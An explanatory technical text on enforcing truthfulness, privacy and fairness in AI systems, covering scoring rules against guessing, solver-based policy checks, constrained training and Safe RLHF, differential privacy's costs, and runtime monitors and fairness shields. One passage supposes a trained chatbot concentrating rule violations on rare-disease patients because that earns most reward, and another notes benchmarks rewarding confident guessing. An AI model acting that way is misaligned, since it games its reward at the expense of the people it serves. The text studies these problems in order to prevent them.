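The assumption of equal likelihood doesn't hold for facts that a model can infer by reasoning. A model may never have seen "572 is less than 120,523", but it can learn the rule that makes the statement true. Kalai and Vempala explicitly exclude such systematic facts. They also see no statistical reason for a model to invent the titles of published articles, most of which appear many times in training text, or to contradict a document it has been given. Models do make these mistakes, but the theorem doesn't show that they are unavoidable.

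A model can also avoid the bounds by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, and it avoids the bounds because it is not calibrated in the theorem's sense, which compares how often a model produces various kinds of text with how often they occur in real writing. Calibration of stated confidence is different. A chatbot could say "I don't know" far more often than people do in print and still be right 90 per cent of the time when it claims to be 90 per cent sure.

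### Rewards for guessing

After pre-training, developers can teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage it. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 questions out of 100 and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing raises its expected score from 70 to 73. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still have ranked "I don't know" below a reasonably good answer containing a falsehood.

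They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. In the example above, guessing would then lower the expected score from 70 to −170. Testers could repeat the questions with different thresholds and check whether the model abstains when it should. This specification requires no access to the model's beliefs, only questions with known answers.

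The arithmetic correctly describes what such tests reward. It is harder to say how much of the problem the tests cause, because developers can also train models on rewards that never appear on a public leaderboard. Better scoring rewards a model for acknowledging gaps in its knowledge, but it can't fill those gaps.

### Translating claims into logic

When a reliable document exists, a program may be able to check a claim against it by deduction. The first step is *autoformalization*, the automatic translation of ordinary language into statements a machine can reason about. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) applies this to the instructions of AI agents. Amazon sells a commercial version called Bedrock Automated Reasoning checks, which *VERAFI* (2025) describes as based on the same approach. A language model turns a policy into rules written in SMT-LIB, a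 standard language for *solvers*, which are programs that determine whether a set of conditions can all be true together. Each rule also has a plain-language version.

Suppose a company gives study leave only to staff with at least 12 months' service, and a chatbot tells an employee with eight months' service that she qualifies. The translated rule is "leave ⇒ months ≥ 12", the fact is "months = 8", and the claim is "leave". A solver finds that these cannot all be true, so the claim contradicts the policy. If nobody had entered her length of service, the solver would find that she might or might not qualify, and the program could mark the claim as unsupported. *VERAFI* uses its rules less strictly, putting them in an agent's prompt as guidance, so the agent can still break them.

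The solver's deduction is exact, but the translation it relies on may be inaccurate. In the study of graduate-level mathematics that Tolmach and Klaus cite, about a third of the well-formed translations changed the meaning. Company policies could well be harder to translate, since they are often ambiguous. According to *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), researchers rarely scrutinise the translation step.

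To detect ambiguity, that work's system produces several translations of one requirement and uses a solver to check whether they are equivalent. "At least 12 months" could mean 12 months in total or 12 months without a break. The two versions give different results for someone who left and came back, so a person has to choose. The system also translates its formal version back into English and then into logic again to check whether the meaning has changed. A mistake can survive this check if the model mistranslates a phrase in the same way every time. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) therefore warns that even translations that pass need independent expert review before use in safety-critical work.

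Even with a perfect translation, a check shows only that the policy supports the claim. If the company changed its policy last week and the system still has the old one, the chatbot will give employees wrong answers that pass every check.

### Where truth has an exact checker

In formal mathematics, a claim supported by a valid proof is also true, because its premises are axioms and definitions that mathematicians lay down rather than observe. The proof contains everything a checker needs. *Position: Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) cites a system that solved 95.08 per cent of miniF2F, a collection of formal competition problems, with the proof checker Lean certifying each accepted step. If a language model judges the proofs instead, the assurance is again only probabilistic, since such judges sometimes accept wrong proofs.

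Most ordinary assertions have no equivalent of axioms. Lean can check that "the clinic is open at 8.30" follows from "the clinic opens at 8", but it cannot check the opening time. More computing power does not help, because the missing information is a fact about the clinic. Words such as "open" also need a definition before a program can reason about them, since a clinic may answer its telephones an hour before it sees patients.

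Some everyday claims are closer to mathematical claims because an official record makes them true. If a hospital's booking system lists a patient's appointment at 10, the appointment is at 10. A program can check what a chatbot says about the time against that entry, but it cannot use the entry to confirm that the surgeon will be on time.

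## Can several requirements be enforced together in training?

A hospital's AI assistant has to be private, fair, truthful and useful at the same time. Developers can try to train for all four by rewarding useful answers and limiting each kind of violation. This approach, called constrained training, can balance several measured quantities against one another. But it limits violations only on average, so it cannot prevent a particular bad answer, and sometimes no model can meet every limit.

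### Rewards and limits

The usual framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a series of choices. In each state the system takes an action, which earns a reward and leads, perhaps with some randomness, to a new state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The constrained version, which Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, set out, adds k kinds of cost, each with its own limit dᵢ. The task is to find the policy π that

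maximises J_r(π), subject to Jᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for i = 1, …, k.

Here J_r(π) is the average total reward over a run, and Jᵢ(π) is the average total of cost i.

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) treats text generation as a sequential decision process in which the state is the text so far, each action adds a token, and the language model is the policy. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) proposes turning rules such as "Do not reveal private data" into cost functions, alongside others for toxicity and factual errors. Its experiment used a small text-based navigation task with danger zones, where violations are easy to recognise, whereas a cost function for privacy would be a proxy for the actual requirement.

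### The price of a violation

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question in two ways. Answer A earns a reward of 1.0 but breaks a rule 10 per cent of the time. Answer B earns 0.6 and never breaks it. The developer allows violations in at most 2 per cent of answers. The best policy gives A one time in five and B the rest of the time, which reaches the 2 per cent limit and earns 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 on average.

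Developers usually find such policies with *Lagrange multipliers*. A multiplier λ is the price of one unit of violation, and each limit has its own. Training then maximises

J_r(π) − λ₁(J₁(π) − d₁) − … − λₖ(Jₖ(π) − dₖ).

In the example, A scores 1 − 0.1λ after the penalty for its violations, and B scores 0.6. The scores are equal when λ = 4. If λ is lower, the chatbot should always give A, and if it is higher, always B. A mix is optimal only when λ = 4. This value also measures how much reward the chatbot loses to the limit on violations. Raising the limit from 2 to 3 per cent would let it give A 30 per cent of the time, which would raise its average reward from 0.68 to 0.72. That gain of 0.04 is 4 times the 0.01 increase in the limit.

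Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the training program alternates between two updates. It improves the model at the current price, then changes the price according to

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (violation rate − limit)),

where η sets the step size. Let η be 15 and start with a price of zero. The model gives A, the violation rate is 8 points over the limit, and the price rises by 1.2. After four such rounds it reaches 4.8, and the model switches to B. Each round of B is 2 points under the limit and lowers the price by 0.3, so after three rounds the price is 3.9 and the model returns to A. From then on it gives A in one round out of five.

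The limit therefore takes effect gradually. As *CSPO* (2026) explains, the multiplier accumulates past violations, and training enforces the limit only through the multiplier's growth. In the example, the average over many rounds is right, but each round's model gives either all A or all B. A real model changes more smoothly, but a developer still has to choose one version to release. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses one multiplier per requirement and modifies the updates so that the final version itself converges.

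In 2018 Alekh Agarwal and colleagues used this method to train fair classifiers. They expressed demographic parity and equal error rates as limits on the gaps between groups. In each round, an ordinary learning algorithm trained a classifier on examples weighted according to the current penalties for breaking those limits. The finished system picks one of these classifiers at random for each decision, so two applicants with identical forms can get different decisions, although their chances were the same. In tests the method usually removed most of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. Limits on averages suit these definitions of fairness well because the definitions concern rates.

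### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied constrained training to a chatbot. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. A single preference mixes helpfulness with harmlessness. When someone asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed plan is the more helpful answer and a refusal the more harmless one. The researchers therefore asked workers to rank answers separately for each quality, and to mark an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Workers agreed with one another on 69 per cent of helpfulness judgements and 67 per cent of safety judgements, compared with 62 per cent when they gave one overall preference.

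One network learned to predict helpfulness, which was the reward. Another learned to predict harm, which was a penalty with an adjustable weight. After three rounds of training, the share of answers that workers judged harmful on a test set fell from 53.08 per cent to 2.45 per cent, and human raters also found the answers more helpful. These figures don't isolate the effect of the adjustable weight, because each round also added new data, including, from the second round on, prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. A comparison with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 provides better evidence. The very high and very low weights sacrificed one goal to the other, and even the middle ones did worse than the adjustable weight, with GPT-4 as the judge.

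Dai and colleagues first wrote the rule as a requirement that every answer have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily ensure that, so they required instead that the average cost plus a margin d be at most zero. This is weaker than a limit on how often the model does harm, because the negative costs of harmless answers can offset the positive cost of a harmful one. For example, nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 average −0.8, which satisfies the rule for any d up to 0.8. The cost is also a proxy for harm, computed by a network that correctly classified about 85 per cent of answers as safe or unsafe in the second and third rounds.

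Later work changes different parts of Safe RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and adds a Seldonian test. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training. The 2026 paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades reward against cost as the model generates text.

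Other papers change how the penalty is set. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. In the example with A and B, this would give the right mixture if the penalty applied only to violations above the budget and exceeded 4 per unit. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the penalty adjustable but sets a maximum. This stops the penalty from growing forever, but the maximum must be high enough. With a maximum of 3, answer A would still be worth 0.7, and the model would keep breaking the rule 10 per cent of the time.

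### Whose answers use up the budget

A limit on the average rate of violations doesn't rule out any particular violation. At a million answers a day, the best policy in the example breaks the rule 20,000 times and still complies. The limit also doesn't control which users are affected. If one question in fifty comes from patients with a rare disease, a model could break the rule in every answer to them and stay within the 2 per cent limit. Training will push the model towards this if breaking the rule earns the most reward with those patients. A developer can set a separate limit for them, but has to identify the group beforehand.

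A developer can subtract a penalty from the reward when a system breaks a rule, or use a safety filter that checks each action. Quint and colleagues tried both approaches on simple control tasks and video games. One of their rules forbids dithering, such as moving left, right, left, right. The penalty applies whenever this happens, while the filter replaces any move that would complete the pattern with the next best one. The filter prevented every violation because software could recognise the pattern exactly and another move was always available. To stop a system from revealing a diagnosis in the same way, a developer would need an equally reliable test for whether an output reveals one.

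Limiting the average violation score to zero would also rule out every violation, provided no score can be negative. But developers can estimate that average only from sampled answers to the training prompts, and a user may ask something quite different. Developers can still use constrained training to make violations rare and a filter to catch some of those that remain.

### What private training does to accuracy

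Differential privacy can't be enforced by adding another penalty to the training loss, because it is a condition on the training procedure and not on the model's answers. A developer who wants both privacy and truthfulness therefore has to train the model with differential privacy and measure how that affects its accuracy.

Ramesh and colleagues did this with GPT-J 6B, a model with a public training set that ends in 2020. They collected 124 Wikipedia articles on AI topics, many of which didn't exist before then, and 231 science articles written since. They mixed these with 20,000 other articles and fine-tuned the model to write an article from its title, with and without differential privacy. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, split each generated article into claims and checked them against the real one. The scores are the average percentage of claims that the real article supported:

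| Training | AI topics | Science topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Not fine-tuned | 32.9 | 52.1 |

When the researchers treated every generated article as a separate observation, all the differences between private and non-private fine-tuning were statistically significant. On AI topics, p was 0.009 for ε = 16 and about 0.00002 for ε = 8. That test overstates the evidence somewhat, because each topic had several articles. A second test compared the worst article on each topic. On AI topics, the difference was still significant for ε = 8 (p = 0.007) but not for ε = 16 (p = 0.079).

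Five computer science students also rated claims from 30 AI topics. On half of these topics, both the non-private model and the one with ε = 16 had scored at least 50 per cent. In that half, the average truth rating was 0.51 without privacy and 0.43 with it, and the share of claims supported by the source fell from 0.54 to 0.32. In the lower-scoring half, truth ratings were about equal, at 0.18 and 0.17, but support fell from 0.19 to 0.09. The students agreed with one another much more than with the automatic checker, so the percentages in the table are rough. The human ratings suggest that the checker may understate the harm.

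Much of the gap seems to arise because the private models learn less from fine-tuning, rather than because they lose knowledge. They scored close to the model that had no fine-tuning, and privacy made almost no difference on older Wikipedia articles. When the researchers left the new articles out of fine-tuning, the private models scored higher than the non-private one, although some of the averages and quartiles reported for this experiment are inconsistent. Learning less still leads to false statements, because the private models make almost as many claims as the non-private one. When asked about AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding system, the non-private model wrongly described it as a tool for generating molecular structures, and both private models described it as a video game.

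VaultGemma, which Google trained privately from the start, shows larger losses. It scored 43.2 per cent on the AI topics and 39.5 per cent on the science topics. Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size but with different training data, scored 51.9 and 50.4. Gemma 2, which shares VaultGemma's training data but is twice as large, scored 49.4 and 50.3. Neither comparison isolates the effect of privacy, but the gaps are similar. On science, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that is older than the articles.

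### Flatter predictions

Ramesh and colleagues propose that private training spreads a model's probability more evenly across possible next tokens. Suppose an ordinary model gives the right year for an event a probability of 70 per cent and each of six wrong years 5 per cent. If the noise in private training changes these figures to 40 and 10 per cent, the chance of a wrong year doubles from 30 to 60 per cent, although the right year is still the most likely.

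The researchers measured this flattening in the private versions of GPT-J. They also reproduced the effect in a toy model that learned from 200 random draws from the 2,000 true statements among 25,000 possible ones. The more noise they added to its counts, the more false statements it produced. In GPT-J, however, the predictions were also flatter on older articles, where accuracy hardly changed. The private and non-private models' likely tokens were more similar on those articles than on new topics, which suggests that the noise does the most damage where it changes the order of the candidate tokens.

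Repetition helps a private model learn a fact, as expected from a guarantee that covers single records. In a test without privacy protection, a small pre-trained model learned invented facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none. These thresholds don't carry over to models trained on very large batches, such as VaultGemma, which has learned many common facts despite its ε of 2.

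### What private training does to small groups

Private training can also make a model less fair. Early research found that examples from small groups tend to have longer gradients, which private training shortens more when it clips them. The model therefore learns less from these examples, even though it most needs to learn from them.

In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested how general the problem is on six datasets, mostly with ε = 5. Privacy reduced overall accuracy on all six and significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four. The results depended on the measure. On one income dataset the accuracy gap grew, but the gap on another standard measure, which scores how well a model ranks people, did not change significantly. Choosing training settings specifically for private models, which some researchers had suggested would eliminate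 the problem, narrowed the accuracy gap on three datasets but removed the effect of privacy in only one. Trying many settings on the same data also leaks some information about it.

Group size doesn't fully explain which groups lose the most accuracy. Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, trained image generators on photographs of faces, then used the generated faces to train classifiers and tested those on real photographs. With ε = 10, rarer groups lost more on one dataset (a correlation of −0.73), but the other dataset showed no such pattern. Even on the first dataset, people in their twenties and Latino people lost over 20 per cent on the main measure, though each group made up more than 15 per cent of the data. With ε = 1, the link to group size disappeared on the first dataset too, but the classifiers were barely better than chance, so no group had much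 accuracy left to lose.

Training language models with differential privacy may reduce some stereotyping. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) compared how often models give a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to an alternative. On one set of sentence pairs, VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, preferred the stereotype 58 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for Gemma 3. A score of 50 per cent would mean no preference. Results for text the models wrote were mixed. Tests that asked the models to classify people or answer questions showed little about bias because all the models performed close to chance.

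### When no policy meets every limit

Suppose the developer in the first example also requires an average reward of at least 0.7. With violations capped at 2 per cent, the chatbot's highest possible average reward is 0.68, so no mixture of A and B meets both requirements. During training, the penalty weights would keep rising. Weights that keep rising suggest a conflict but don't prove one, because the training program may have missed a policy that meets every requirement.

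One response is to relax a limit. Each extra percentage point of violations adds 0.04 to the reward, so raising the limit on violations from 2 to 2.5 per cent makes up the missing 0.02 and allows a reward of exactly 0.7. Other trade-offs are much worse. Loosening the privacy limit from ε = 8 to ε = 16 raised GPT-J's score on AI topics by 2.2 points, but it also raised the factor by which one record can change the probability of a result from about 3,000 to nearly 9 million.

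The developer can also rank the requirements, meeting the most important first and then doing as well as possible on the next. If the limit on violations comes first, the chatbot's reward is 0.68, which is below its target. Anyone who fixes ε before training and accepts whatever accuracy results has in effect ranked privacy above truthfulness. A strict ranking can lead to bad trade-offs, because it accepts any loss on a lower requirement for the smallest gain on a higher one.

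A third choice is to refuse. A Seldonian algorithm returns no model when none passes its test. A released model can also decline particular questions, and a privately trained one could say "I don't know" about facts too rare for it to have learned. Ramesh and colleagues expect that training a model to do this could reduce the conflict without removing it, but they did not test it. The developer would also need to limit refusals. If the rare facts mostly concern small groups, those groups would get most of the refusals, which would replace a truthfulness problem with a fairness problem.

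All three responses assume that the available policies are fixed. A new answer C that earned 0.9 and broke the rule 1 per cent of the time would meet both of the chatbot's limits. The hospital might make a comparable improvement by leaving patients' records out of training and letting the assistant look them up when a doctor needs them. The model could then state a diagnosis correctly without memorising it, but the hospital would have to control which records the assistant can open and where it can send them.

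## Can a filter enforce requirements that compare several runs?

Suppose a hospital's assistant can look up patients' records but must not reveal diagnoses to visitors. It replies "I can't discuss that" when a visitor asks about a patient with HIV, and "She's comfortable" when a visitor asks about anyone else. Neither reply mentions a diagnosis, so a filter that checks each conversation separately would pass both. But a visitor who has noticed the pattern can infer the diagnosis from the refusal. Detecting this leak requires comparing two runs, and an ordinary safety filter checks only one run at a time.

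### Hyperproperties and k-safety

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) worked out the general theory of hyperproperties, which apply to a system's whole set of runs rather than to each run separately, as trace properties do. One of their main examples is *noninterference*, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. It requires that the actions of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users observe. In the hospital's case, changing a diagnosis in the records must not change any reply to a visitor.

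A hyperproperty is *k-safety* if every violation appears in the opening stretches of at most k runs, and neither later events nor further runs can repair it. Ordinary safety properties are the case k = 1. For a system whose replies depend only on its inputs, noninterference is 2-safety, because two runs with the same questions but different diagnoses and replies prove a violation. The rule that a lender must give similar applicants the same decision is also 2-safety. Clarkson and Schneider describe a secret split into k pieces that takes k runs to reveal. A chatbot could identify a woman this way by revealing her postcode, birth date and job title in separate conversations.

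Blocking some of a system's runs can make it violate a hyperproperty, though never a trace property. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If a filter blocks the runs that use the first two options, the program always outputs the secret. Blocking runs cannot cause a violation of a k-safety rule, because if such a rule holds for a set of runs, it also holds for every subset.

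### Comparing probabilities

Strict noninterference rules out much ordinary software. Ahmadian and Torfah (2026), in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties*, point out that even a password checker violates it, because rejecting a guess reveals that the guess was wrong. A chatbot also picks its words partly at random, so two replies may differ for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis. *Probabilistic noninterference* requires only that the secret not change the probability of any reply. Two runs are not enough to check this. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one probability to within 1 percentage point with 95 per cent confidence takes about 18,400 runs, and the tester needs an estimate for each diagnosis.

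Differential privacy is harder still to check, because each run trains a whole model. An auditor would need 10,000 training runs on average to see a leak with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the definition covers every pair of neighbouring datasets. A filter on the finished model can't replace a proof about the training procedure, because it has access to the result of only one training run and not to the probabilities of other results.

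### What a monitor can conclude

Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, describes how a monitor can check a 2-safety rule while a system is in use. It stores past runs and compares each new run with them, step by step. For a hospital assistant without randomness, the rule could be

for all runs r and r′: same questions in r and r′ ⇒ same replies in r and r′.

If two runs together break the rule, the monitor reports a violation, and later runs cannot change that result. But the monitor cannot in general confirm that the system complies, because the next run may break the rule when compared with a stored one. If visitors rarely ask the same question twice, finding no violations is very weak evidence of compliance. The number of comparisons also grows from 4,950 pairs for 100 runs to about 50 million for 10,000, although practical tools can skip many of them.

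For some hyperproperties, a monitor cannot even establish a violation. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is a limit on the average response time over all runs. Enough fast runs could still bring the average under the limit, however slow the earlier ones were.

Long-run fairness has the same problem. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that no monitor can reliably estimate the share of applicants a system will accept in the limit without assumptions about how the system may change. A lender that has refused everyone might refuse everyone forever or start accepting everyone tomorrow, and its record so far is the same in both cases. A monitor can calculate the share accepted so far and, if the chance of acceptance never changes, estimate that chance from past decisions.

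If a monitor's 95 per cent confidence interval has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong at each moment, it will almost certainly be wrong at some moment in an endless run. A regulator who may act at any time needs an interval with a 95 per cent chance of being right throughout the run, which usually has to be wider.

### When a filter can intervene

Shutting a system down can break a privacy rule, because an attacker may learn something from the fact that it stopped. Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties*, therefore study enforcers that correct a system's outputs while it keeps running. They want an enforcer to be *sound*, meaning that the corrected system always meets the specification, and *transparent*, meaning that the enforcer changes an output only if that output would create a *losing prefix*. A losing prefix is a record of events after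 which no strategy can guarantee compliance, so it corresponds to a state outside the safe set.

Losing prefixes can arise long before anyone breaks the rule. Suppose a lender must give the same decision to any two applicants whose incomes differ by at most 1,000. It refuses someone who earns 48,000 and approves someone who earns 50,000. Both decisions comply, but if someone who earns 49,000 applies next, either answer will break the rule. Leaving a wider gap between refusals and approvals only delays the problem, because a series of applicants at intervals of 1,000 could fill it. The lender can be certain of complying only if it gives everyone the same answer. *Fairness Through Awareness* avoids this by letting the chance of approval change gradually with income, but then the enforcer has to compare probabilities again.

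Whether enforcement is possible depends on how the runs arrive. If a known number of runs proceed side by side, the enforcer can treat them as one larger run and solve a game against the environment, as a shield does. Coenen and colleagues consider specifications that apply to all combinations of runs. For these, a sound and transparent enforcer exists if the enforcer has a winning strategy in the game. If runs come one after another without limit, the enforcer cannot change the finished ones. Coenen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every such specification, whether it is enforceable in this setting.

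The sequential problem becomes solvable if the enforcer only has to finish the current run consistently with the earlier ones, without guaranteeing that the next run can be finished consistently too. This weaker requirement is reasonable when errors are rare. But in the lending example, the enforcer would allow the approval of the applicant who earns 50,000 and then have no valid answer for the applicant who earns 49,000.

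Coenen and colleagues tested the side-by-side version on a program that controls two processes' access to a shared resource. The requirement was that if the processes swap roles, the program must swap its decisions. For two runs, building and solving the game took 313 seconds. The enforcer could then process 10,000 steps in about 0.15 seconds. For more than two runs, the tool had not finished building the game after two hours. The specification involved only ten of the program's on/off outputs, whereas a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at every step.

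### Joining two copies of a network

Treating several runs as one also helps to check a system before anyone uses it. Clarkson and Schneider prove that any k-safety requirement on a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) applies this idea to neural networks that make yes-or-no decisions. The method joins two copies of a network, gives each copy a different applicant, and adds an output that is 1 if the decisions differ and 0 otherwise. A standard network verifier then searches for two similar applicants who make this output 1. If no such pair exists, the network treats all similar applicants alike, including people unlike anyone in its training data.

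Checking only near the training data can be misleading. On one income dataset, Khedr and Shoukry certified 81 to 100 per cent of cases this way, depending on the definition of "similar", but 6 to 66 per cent when they checked all possible pairs.

They also trained networks to reduce the largest possible difference in their outputs for two similar applicants. In one set of tests, applicants counted as similar if they differed only in a sensitive attribute, such as race. On four standard datasets, the ordinary networks had certified shares of 2 to 47 per cent. The new training raised these to between 70 and 100 per cent and lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points. Each share is a percentage of the combinations of categories in the data, so a combination that describes one person counts as much as one that describes thousands. In other tests, similar applicants could also differ slightly in numerical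 features. That rule has the same flaw as the lender's rule, because a yes-or-no network that satisfies it across the whole range of incomes cannot base its decisions on income.

These networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 20 or 30 neurons each. Joining two copies squares the number of on-off patterns a verifier may have to consider, from about 10^12 to 10^24 for a network with 40 ReLUs. Direct verification is already impractical for a single copy of a modern language model.

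### Testing pairs

A tester can compare runs of a much larger model without looking at its weights. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) introduces Nomos, a language for writing such comparisons as rules. Its tool turns each rule into a program that picks an input, changes it as the rule specifies, runs the model on both versions and compares the results. One rule is that adding felonies to a defendant's record should not lower the predicted risk of reoffending. A neural network trained on the COMPAS data violated 7 of its 12 rules, and a model that rated hotel reviews violated all four of its rules. Another rule is that a program landing a simulated spacecraft should not succeed less often when the ground is lowered, since that gives it more time. Checking this rule takes ten pairs of landings, so it is a 20-safety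 property.

A test that finds no violations proves nothing about untested pairs, but the usual statistical bounds apply if the tester draws pairs independently from a stated distribution. Ahmadian and Torfah extend statistical checks to rules about the worst case, such as the largest effect that any secret has on the probability of a reply. Hoeffding's inequality is enough for averages, but for maximums they use extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the largest values in a sample and depends on assumptions about rare cases.

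### Treating a year of decisions as one run

A run-time filter can enforce some kinds of fairness if its designer treats, say, a year of decisions as one run, rather than each decision. The gap between two groups' acceptance rates is then a property of a single run, which the filter can track. This changes the requirement slightly, because the filter also corrects gaps that arise by luck. A model that gives both groups the same chance may still accept 7 of the first 10 applicants from one group and only 4 of the first 10 from the other.

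Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, built filters of this kind. For each applicant, the shield receives the person's group, the model's recommendation and the cost of overriding it. The shield then makes the final decision. Its designer chooses a number of decisions T and a permitted gap κ, and computes the policy that

minimises the expected total cost of overrides, subject to gap ≤ κ after T decisions in every possible run.

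Suppose a lender has accepted 6 of 10 applicants from group A and 3 of 10 from group B. Five more applicants are due, all from B, and the two acceptance rates may differ by at most 0.2 at the end. Group A's rate will stay at 0.6, so B's must reach at least 0.4. If the lender accepts k of the five, B's rate will be (3 + k)/15, so k must be at least 3. The shield can let the model reject two of the five, but it must then accept the rest.

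To find the cheapest way of doing this, an algorithm works backwards from the last decision. At the end, a record has value 0 if the gap is within the limit and infinity if it is not. Before that, the value is the average, over possible next applicants, of

min{value after following the model, cost + value after overriding it}.

Suppose two applicants are left and the lender needs one more acceptance. The model rejects the first, a borderline case that costs 1 to override. If the shield lets the rejection stand, there is a 50 per cent chance that the model will accept the last applicant, a 25 per cent chance of an override that costs 1, and a 25 per cent chance of an override that costs 5. Waiting costs 1.5 on average, so the shield overrides the model now.

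The algorithm needs only the numbers of applicants and acceptances in each group, not the full history. For 100 decisions with equal override costs, this reduces about 2 × 10^90 possible histories to at most about 10^8 combinations of counts. Computing the shield took about a second. The designer must also estimate how often each kind of applicant will appear. According to Cano and colleagues, a poor estimate may raise the cost of overrides but does not affect the fairness guarantee.

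### Shields for repeated audits

The shield described so far, which Cano and colleagues call FinHzn, guarantees fairness at one date. Regulators often check every quarter or year, so the other three designs are meant to keep the cumulative gap within the limit at the end of every period.

*Static-Fair* reuses the same FinHzn shield in each period. The combined decisions can be unfair even if every period is fair by itself. Suppose a lender accepts 80 per cent of each group in the first year, when 90 applicants come from A and 10 from B. In the second year it accepts 20 per cent of each group, with 10 applicants from A and 90 from B. Over the two years it has accepted 74 per cent of A and 26 per cent of B. Static-Fair guarantees fairness across periods only if the two groups have equal numbers of applicants in each period.

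*Static-BW* keeps each group's acceptance rate within a fixed band, for example between 0.4 and 0.6. Rates that stay in the band in every period also stay in it overall. For a band of that width, the guarantee requires at least five applicants from each group in each period. *Dynamic* recalculates the shield at the start of each period from the totals so far, so it can correct earlier imbalances. It also needs enough applicants from each group.

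Cano and colleagues tested the shields on models trained with four standard datasets, including COMPAS. They used demographic parity and *equal opportunity*, which compares acceptance rates only among people who merit acceptance. Without a shield, the models exceeded the permitted gap in 44 per cent of cases for demographic parity and 65 per cent for equal opportunity. With FinHzn they never did. The other three shields had these results over ten periods of 50 decisions:

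| Shield | Demographic parity: condition held | Demographic parity: fair | Equal opportunity: condition held | Equal opportunity: fair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static-Fair | 0% | 95.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Static-BW | 43.8% | 83.1% | 4.1% | 56.4% |
| Dynamic | 100% | 100% | 49.8% | 100% |

"Condition held" means that the assumptions behind the guarantee were true. Static-Fair and Dynamic often worked well even when those assumptions were false, but in those cases they were only heuristics, with no guarantee.

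Cano and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small in most cases. With a permitted gap of 0.1, that description fits FinHzn under demographic parity, where the average loss never exceeded 9 points. Under equal opportunity, the average loss ranged from about 2 to 60 points, and it exceeded 50 points on German credit data with gender as the protected attribute.

One possible reason is that a guarantee for every run must hold even when the groups are very uneven in size. Suppose the first 99 of 100 applicants come from group B and the last may come from group A. If the last does come from A, group A's acceptance rate will be either 0 or 1. To be sure of keeping the gap within 0.1, the shield must therefore have already accepted at least 90 per cent of B or at most 10 per cent. Equal opportunity makes small groups more likely because it counts only applicants who merit acceptance.

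These shields work only on yes-or-no decisions and need each person's group as an input. They could work with a language model that screens job applications, but not with one that holds open-ended conversations.

### Energy shields

A shield that follows the model until the last moment tends to leave the gap close to its limit. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, propose a gentler method that intervenes by chance, more often as the imbalance grows. In their example, two companies make equal bids for advertising slots, so each should get about half. A simple shield might do nothing until company A's share was about to leave the range from 0.4 to 0.6, then force the next decision. An energy shield instead computes a probability of intervening from A's share so far, μ. One such function is

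ζ(μ) = 4(μ − 0.5)².

If A has had 60 per cent of the slots, the shield has a 4 per cent chance of giving A's next slot to B. The chance rises to 16 per cent if A has had 70 per cent of the slots, and to 100 per cent if A has had all of them. The shield never changes a decision that would reduce the imbalance.

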